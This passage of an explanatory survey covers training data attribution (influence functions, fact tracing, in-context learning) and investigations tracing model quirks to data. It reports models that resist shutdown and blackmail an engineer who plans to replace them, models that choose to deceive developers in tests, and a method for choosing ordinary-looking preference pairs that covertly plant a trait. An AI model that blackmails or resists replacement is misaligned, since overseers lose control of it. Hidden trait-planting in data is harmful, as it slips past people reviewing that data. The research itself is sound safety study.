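A more serious problem with large networks is that the formula assumes training reached a single best set of parameters. A large network has many equally good sets, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. Earlier studies had found that influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score more narrowly, as a measure of how the output would change if we nudged the finished model to fit the document better while keeping its parameters and other predictions nearly unchanged. They expect the score to miss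 larger events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it using EK-FAC. This method treats the network's layers as independent and describes each one with two much smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It then corrects the scale along each main direction. They apply it only to the feed-forward layers, not to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

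The calculation also requires a gradient for every candidate document, with one entry for each parameter in the layers. Grosse and colleagues save work by comparing each document with dozens of questions at once. They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports that the training passages with the most influence on an answer changed with the size of the model. In one test, the answer was an assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about colonial bishops or coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind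 a computer named Hal. Influence was also spread across many passages, which counts against the idea that typical answers are memorised.

Surprisingly, a passage had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A co-occurrence count ignores order, so it would count passages equally whichever phrases came first.

### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

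Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4 (160 billion tokens in 365 million passages) and searched the entire corpus with a method called TrackStar. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stores it, so a new question doesn't require another pass through the corpus. The index takes up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages rank highest.

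They retrieved passages for 5,415 facts and checked whether the top ten for each fact included one that supports it. They also measured how much the probability of the right answer rose after one extra training step on a retrieved passage. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, a word-matching formula, and Gecko, a neural network that compares meanings.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
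|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most increase the model's probability of producing it. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised that probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences retrieved by TrackStar raised it by 0.90.

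Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved suggest how the model guesses. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about another man with an Ethiopian name, a professor in California called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that the poet was born in Amsterdam. Other results look like noise, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

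The second test somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar compares gradients and a training step moves the parameters along a gradient. The test also measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training. Chang and colleagues suggest that a very common fact may leave little trace in the final gradients because the model learned it early. Supporting passages ranked higher in larger models and later in training, so as models improve, the passages that most influence recall of a fact may increasingly be the ones that state it.

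### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. For two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they sampled five million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data and ranked the documents by their influence on each answer.

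Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. For each model, they chose kinds of problem that it got right at least 80% of the time. They measured influence on the whole answer, including the working, and divided it by how much information the answer contained so that long and short answers were comparable.

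They then looked for the answers in the most influential documents, using keywords, a larger language model and checks by hand.

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

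The lower factual figure for the larger model probably reflects more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

The influential documents for slope questions included JavaScript functions that compute (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and textbook exercises with the same formula. A document that scored high for one slope question, such as the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), usually scored high for the others too. Different factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way. Individual documents also had less influence, per unit of information, on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

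Code was overrepresented among the most influential documents for mathematical questions. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were about ten times as common there as in the sample overall, and other sources of code were about twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so it doesn't always help.

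Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures they learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. The shared influence is the best evidence for this. To check whether similar wording caused it, they wrote control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These look like the mathematical questions but require no calculation, and the correlation mostly disappeared when they were used. Some of the remaining correlation seems to come from the way the models lay out their working.

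The missing answers are weaker evidence, since many of them may not have been in the sample at all. For slopes and equations, the researchers found only three worked steps outside the 500 most influential documents. Arithmetic is a better test because, for 13 of the 20 questions, the sample contained answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, though it contained a full answer for only one.

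The study has other limits:

- The sample covers a small part of the training data. The models might rely on rare documents that it missed, which would reverse the conclusion. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they did find are so relevant.
- The answers came from versions of the models that had gone through post-training, but the documents came only from pretraining.
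- The calculation leaves out attention, where some of the reasoning may happen.
- In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. That fits poorly with the idea of small contributions from many documents, although it may be noise.

They also never removed the pretraining documents and retrained, but they did test the method on post-training data, using a reading-comprehension task that often requires arithmetic. After they removed the 2,000 most influential of 8,000 examples, a seven-billion-parameter model got 38% of the answers right, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. This is reasonable evidence that the scores identify examples that matter during a short round of further training. The result may not carry over to pretraining, which is far longer.

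Experiments with artificial data test more directly whether models learn from procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained first on sequences generated by simple algorithms, with no facts in them, then learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics. According to *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different types of procedural data improve different skills. Models can therefore acquire something reusable from procedures alone, though this doesn't show that the documents Ruis and colleagues found had the same effect.

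### What in the data produces in-context learning

Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a fourth review. A base model can often supply the missing label, although its parameters don't change and very few web pages look like this prompt. The skill doesn't seem to come from any single document, so researchers have looked for properties of the training data that could produce it.

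Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied in-context learning using images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight images with their labels, then a ninth for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. But in some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also copy its label from the context. They then tested the model on characters it had never seen, with randomly assigned labels, so it could find the right label only from the context.

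Models got better at in-context learning as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and they needed both. Natural text has both properties. For example, a rare surname may occur ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of articles.

The models that learned well from context were usually bad at remembering fixed labels. They did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with the second most common appearing half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern.

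Burstiness and word frequencies are training data statistics, so this is some of the best evidence that such statistics can cause an ability. But in these experiments the right statistics were necessary and not enough, because recurrent networks, an older design, didn't learn from context when trained on the same data with the same number of parameters.

### Parallel structures in real text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied real text rather than images in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In one medical abstract, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes shortly before "Infant mortality in 2013". The pattern in the first phrase helps a model predict the year in the second, much as the pattern in worked examples helps it complete a prompt.

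To find these pairs, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on an earlier phrase and measured how much better it then predicted a later one:

strength = log p(later token, after the step) − log p(later token, before the step)

In the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token, then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. The table shows how far the models' in-context accuracy fell on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew", relative to models that continued on clean text. Accuracy here means the margin over random guessing.

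| What the researchers replaced | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text in other ways | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, except repeated phrases | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

The models had lost some of their ability to pick up a task from a prompt, but they hadn't forgotten how to do the tasks. When the researchers trained them on 128 examples of each task, they did about as well as the models from the random-token condition. In the third row, accuracy at copying a phrase fell by 82% even though every repeated phrase was left intact. This shows that the skill doesn't come only from text that repeats itself, so the models seem to transfer what they learn from one kind of pattern to another.

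This is good causal evidence, but besides removing useful text, the replacement created templates that end in a random word, which could teach the model to stop relying on templates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose this method partly to make the models unlearn what they had already learned. Training from scratch on text without parallel structures would be a cleaner test, but they couldn't afford it.

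### From documents to parts of the network

Researchers have also traced a component of the network to its training data. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. If a text contains "Puerto Maldonado" and later "Puerto", the head raises the probability of "Maldonado". Many researchers think in-context learning depends on induction heads.

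Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replaced the log-probability of an answer in the influence formula with a measure of how strongly a head shows this behaviour, and calculated gradients only for that head's parameters. They then scored all the training samples from the period when induction heads form in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

The top samples were full of repetition, including XML (a format for storing data), LaTeX (the code behind many scientific papers) and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers repeated that stretch of training with up to 10% of the samples removed or duplicated. Removing the top samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

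In-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50, rose and fell with the heads. This score captures general use of context but not the ability to learn a task from examples. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that something else could have affected both the heads and the score.

They also had a language model describe the patterns in the top samples and write programs to generate more of them. Adding this artificial text strengthened the heads by 10% to 16%. Patterns taken from the smallest model worked better in the largest model than patterns taken from the largest model itself. The influence scores had therefore led to a description of the useful text that did not depend on any particular document.

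However, the induction heads didn't depend on the top samples, since models trained with and without those samples ended up with heads of similar strength. The heads still developed when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period. They call the heads a "collective property" of the training data. An investigator trying to trace the heads to particular documents would have to conclude that almost any large collection of text would have produced them, and that repetitive text made them develop faster.

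### How well attribution predicts retraining

The obvious test of an influence score is to change the data and train again. Researchers often summarise such tests with the linear datamodeling score, which *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) sets out step by step. They draw random subsets S₁, S₂, … of the training data and train a model on each. For every subset, they predict the output by adding up the scores τᵢ of its examples:

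prediction for Sₘ = sum of τᵢ over the examples i in Sₘ

The result is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs. A perfect method would get 1, and random scores would get about 0.

Data attribution methods can score low on language models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its method scored at most 0.11, even after a wide search for good settings, when predicting the effects of further training on Pythia's 14-million-parameter model. This is one method on one tiny model, but nobody can run the same test on a large model's pretraining, because it would require training the model many times.

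Adding up the scores of individual documents can miss their joint effect, however good the scores are. Suppose two documents explain how to calculate a slope and either would be enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each gets a score near zero, but removing both destroys the skill. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that groups of examples with identical individual scores can have very different joint effects. This matters for procedures that appear in thousands of documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant documents make attribution less accurate.

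Retraining is also an unreliable standard, because two runs on the same data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should predict how a change in the data shifts the whole range of models that training could produce. In a small example, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run, so an ordinary influence score would have ranked that point as unimportant. They also prove that influence functions approximate the effect of a data point over a long enough training run, without assuming a single best set of parameters. This helps explain why influence functions work at all on neural networks, but the experiments used much smaller networks than language models.

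Tests that need less compute give mixed results. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining from scratch without the top-ranked samples to check the single-step test that Chang and colleagues used. It calls the single-step test a meaningful substitute for this retraining. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at every task, and simpler baselines were sometimes a reasonable alternative. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution, unlike such baselines, can explain why some data help. It also warns that the examples with the most influence on a model so far may not be the best ones to train it on next.

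For now, a high influence score is a good reason to suspect that a document contributed to a model's behavior, but it is a poor substitute for retraining the model without that document. The scores are more trustworthy for kinds of text than for single documents, because a pattern such as the prominence of code or repetition can hold even when many individual scores are wrong.

### Whether this is a statistical explanation

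If a model's reasoning comes from procedures in many documents, defenders of the data view can point out that the procedures were in the corpus. Their critics can reply that the network still has to carry out the procedures, so we need to know how it does that.

Influence scores are not training data statistics, because they depend on the trained model's gradients. The strength of a parallel structure also depends on a model. In both cases, the researchers needed a network to identify which parts of the corpus to examine. To turn the findings of Ruis and colleagues into a statistic, someone would have to count the documents that work through slopes, equations and other kinds of problem, then use the counts to predict which kinds a new model will solve. This is possible in principle, but a classifier would have to recognise the method each document uses, because a JavaScript function and a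 geometry exercise can share a method while sharing few words. If the predictions held up, the counts would statistically explain which skills a model has.

The same counts would not explain particular answers. The line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) has a slope of −1, and the corpus needn't contain that fact. As with the capital of France, the correct answer predicts the model's answer only if the model gets it right. If the model answers 1 instead, we can't tell from the number of slope documents whether it lost the minus sign, mixed up the points or guessed. At this level, "procedural knowledge" refers to a computation inside the network and explains only where that computation came from. Even more is left unexplained when a model produces new mathematical results, because it has to choose which of many procedures to combine.

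However, the data and the mechanism can both be causes of the same behavior. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that a trained network's output equals its output before training plus a sum of small contributions, apart from a term for a routine penalty on large parameters. Each contribution belongs to one training example, one parameter and one training step. Adding them up by example shows what each piece of data contributed, and adding them up by parameter shows the same for each part of the network. Barez and colleagues likewise treat data attribution as a branch of research on networks' internal workings.

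The sum is exact, but it describes only the training run that took place. If we removed one example, every later step would change, and so would the contributions of all the other examples. Even with a complete record of how the data shaped a model, we would not know what a different corpus would have produced.

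## Whether reading the data reveals the cause of a strange behaviour

Someone who notices a strange habit in a model usually wants to find and remove the text that caused it. Unlike glitch tokens, most odd behaviours don't involve one exact string, and training has several stages, so it isn't obvious which data to read. In 2026, developers and outside researchers described several investigations in enough detail to show when reading the data helps.

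### Goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The pattern became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The first real clue came from ChatGPT usage records. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet in general would have been spread more evenly.

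The instructions explained why Nerdy responses were whimsical, but not why goblins multiplied from one model to the next. The investigators therefore looked at reinforcement learning, comparing answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose in responses given with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses given without them.

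OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit worse. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so answers that show a habit rewarded in one round of training can end up in the next round's data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

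This is good evidence that the reward contributed, because comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in topic. The evidence for the loop is more circumstantial. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. That fits the loop, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It made both changes together, so a drop in goblin mentions in a later model wouldn't show how much each change mattered.

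### English speakers who got answers in Russian

Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found the likely cause by looking first inside the network and then at the data, as they report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

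The method uses two copies of the model. One copy turns activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, into a description in English. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activations accurately.

In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five conversations they examined, each of which ended in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to focus excessively on inferring the user's "real" native language.

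This suggested that the fine-tuning data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The researchers later found examples of this kind.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to rebuild the activations and still be wrong about what they do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the descriptions often invent details, which is why the team looks for recurring themes. But here the descriptions led to a correct prediction about the training data, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the faulty examples caused the behaviour. Proof would require retraining the model without those examples.

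A simple program can find this fault by comparing the language of each prompt with that of its response, but suspecting the fault in the first place was harder. A search for Russian text would also have returned a lot of good training data. Neither this cause nor the goblin reward was in the pretraining corpus, so even a complete index of that corpus would have missed both.

### Blackmail and stories about hostile AI

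Anthropic has traced a more serious behaviour, blackmail, to pretraining, but on weaker evidence. In a 2025 test set in a fictional company, a model receives information that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

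Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models:

- **Accidental reward:** the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless encouraged blackmail by mistake.
- **Spillover:** training for other abilities generalised badly.
- **A gap in safety training:** nothing had taught Claude how to act in such situations, so it fell back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do.

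They think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model uses tools and acts on its own. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the Claude character more than it had shaped the model's general expectations about AI. However, the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

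The researchers also tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

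Finally, they continued training with reinforcement learning and found that behaviour kept improving, even in a model trained on none of the extra documents. They take this as evidence against both accidental reward and spillover. It is weak evidence against spillover, though, because those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness.

The story experiments are good evidence that documents resembling pretraining text can reduce blackmail. They don't show that stories about hostile AI caused the blackmail, because good examples could counteract a tendency whatever its origin. A direct test would be to remove the suspected stories from the corpus and repeat the training. The high blackmail rates in other companies' models fit the theory, since all of these companies train on web text, but their safety training may have had similar gaps.

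Anthropic's public statement was more definite than the technical account. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". In October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

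Another of the experiments shows how easily a reader can misjudge training data. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptation in situations much like the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A reader who labelled the transcripts by what the assistant did would have given both sets the same label.

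### Pretraining on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to a direct test by changing the pretraining corpus. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most text about AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in the third model's synthetic documents and well in the fourth's.

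They then asked each base model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 questions, and the researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

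| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for the acceptable actions. Removing text about AI made that preference stronger, which is causal evidence that some of this text does harm. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell which text was responsible.

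Adding bad examples had a small effect on the questions they matched and no effect on other questions. Adding good examples had a very large effect on both kinds of question. These results fit the finding that good stories reduce blackmail better than they fit the claim that bad stories cause it.

Post-training can also change the effect of pretraining data. The researchers gave all four models the same post-training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with extra bad examples was now *less* misaligned than the ordinary one, so anyone who had predicted the assistants' choices from the amount of text about hostile AI would have got the direction wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for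 post-training to target.

The timing of the good examples mattered less than one might expect. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, and these models are too small for a realistic blackmail test, which requires a model to use tools over a long task.

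### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case in which training data caused a behaviour, but no one could tell by reading the data. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to favour the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

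In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) show the effect in seven further tasks. They also summarise Cloud and colleagues' theorem that a small enough training step on a teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters are the student's plus a small change d. For a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, it changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes:

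d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and the formula doesn't depend on the topic of the data. But the argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters.

In real models, the effect also depends on other conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappears when fine-tuning adjusts all of an open model's parameters. It appears with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small add-on to the parameters, but only when the add-on is neither too small nor too large. It also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves when the add-on was medium-sized. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

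| System prompt in fine-tuning | Test: "You are Qwen…" | Test: no prompt | Test: "You are ChatGPT…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the rate is highest when the two prompts match. All the students are the same model, Qwen, so the name in the prompt doesn't have to be correct. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. It is therefore unlikely to explain most habits from pretraining, where developers adjust all the parameters and don't start from a teacher's parameters.

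*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can pick up a preference from a teacher model's numbers. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. This shift affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers, in ways that depend on the details of that network. The student can best imitate the numbers by learning the same shift, which makes it favour cats when someone asks it about animals.

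The researchers tested this by removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote numbers, without changing its instructions. Students trained on those numbers picked up almost none of the preference. The strength of the shift also predicted which of 16 animals a student would learn to prefer. Adding the shift directly to the original model didn't change its preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. Other models represent the same ideas with different shifts, so the numbers seldom work on them.

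Preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, are more troubling because the effect can cross between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how to choose ordinary-looking pairs that instil a trait. Let s be an instruction that describes the trait, x a prompt, and y⁺ and y⁻ the better and worse answers. Each pair gets the score

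w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

The score is positive if the instruction makes a model lean more towards the better answer. Any one pair reveals almost nothing, but training on the highest-scoring pairs produces the trait, even in a different model from the one used for scoring.

Researchers can recover a hidden trait, but not by reading the data. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then look for a parameter change that is nearly the same each time, since the skills vary by task but the trait does not. When they exaggerate that change, the model starts mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search for prompts that reflect the trait hidden in the preference data.

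### Removing the suspicious examples

Removing the examples responsible for a behaviour doesn't always help, even when they look suspicious. It did help in an investigation by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. After training on preference pairs, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

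Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces this to the data. For 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They made the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In the top pairs, the prompt asked for offensive or explicit text, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused.

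The researchers then retrained the model on altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. Twenty models had written the answers, and leaving out answers from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI or Anthropic offered, because changing the suspected data changed the behaviour. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as judge.

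In 2026, other researchers had much less success tracing the habits of a typical assistant to its training data. They fine-tuned Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter base model on about 25,000 example answers, then looked for the examples behind habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, or putting words in bold. They ranked the examples in several ways, including with influence functions and with a language model as judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally weakened the habits no more than removing the same number at random.

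The methods themselves seemed sound. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. The judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the 6,000 examples it ranked highest reduced the rate to zero.

Many of the assistant's habits also appeared in models fine-tuned only on coding or only on reasoning problems. The researchers suspect that the examples switched the model into an assistant-like mode that already included these habits, rather than teaching them. To test this, they cut off an assistant's answers just before a habit appeared and had the base model continue. The base model showed most of the habits too, so they may come from the instructions and worked reasoning in its training data.

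The main exception was refusing requests. Fine-tuning did seem to teach the model to refuse, and removing the relevant examples made it refuse less. Fine-tuning also seemed to teach the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, but filtering didn't remove that behaviour.

The result for bold text is the least certain. Deleting every bold marker from the examples didn't make the model use bold in fewer answers, but someone who quickly repeated the experiment found that removing bold from the right examples did help. The whole study also used a small-scale version of fine-tuning that needs less compute, so a full-scale run could turn out differently.

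### Predicting what preference data will teach

All these investigations began after a model had misbehaved. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict, before training, what a model would learn from preference data. They used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs from the Olmo project, and the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B.

They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They grouped features that tend to occur together, then calculated for each group R and each pair of answers

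u = (1/|R|) Σ ([feature is in the preferred answer] − [feature is in the rejected answer])

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and the sum covers all the features in the group. Suppose a group has four features related to web links. If three occur only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, u is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. When u is positive across many pairs, links appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so the model should produce more answers with links after training.

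The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in how much the different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about how the model would change on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), and many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict answers to quite different prompts.

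Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* lists some surprises found this way. Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially when the request was presented as fiction. It also taught them to offer links on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. Overall flattery hardly changed, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. One group of pairs favoured fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which few developers would think to test for.

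The researchers also planted a known fault by adding goblins to the answers for 5% of the prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Their method identified the problem, and several changes to the data or the training greatly reduced it. They had only partial success with the invented links, and none of their changes fully removed the flattery about physics.

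Goblins are an easy test because the word itself appears in the preferred answers. Pairs chosen to pass on a trait subliminally would be a much harder test. The method also requires the answers to exist before training starts, but OpenAI's goblins began in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its answers during training. Goodfire plans to extend the method to reinforcement learning by tracking which concepts are strengthened as training proceeds.

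## What stands in the way of analysing training data

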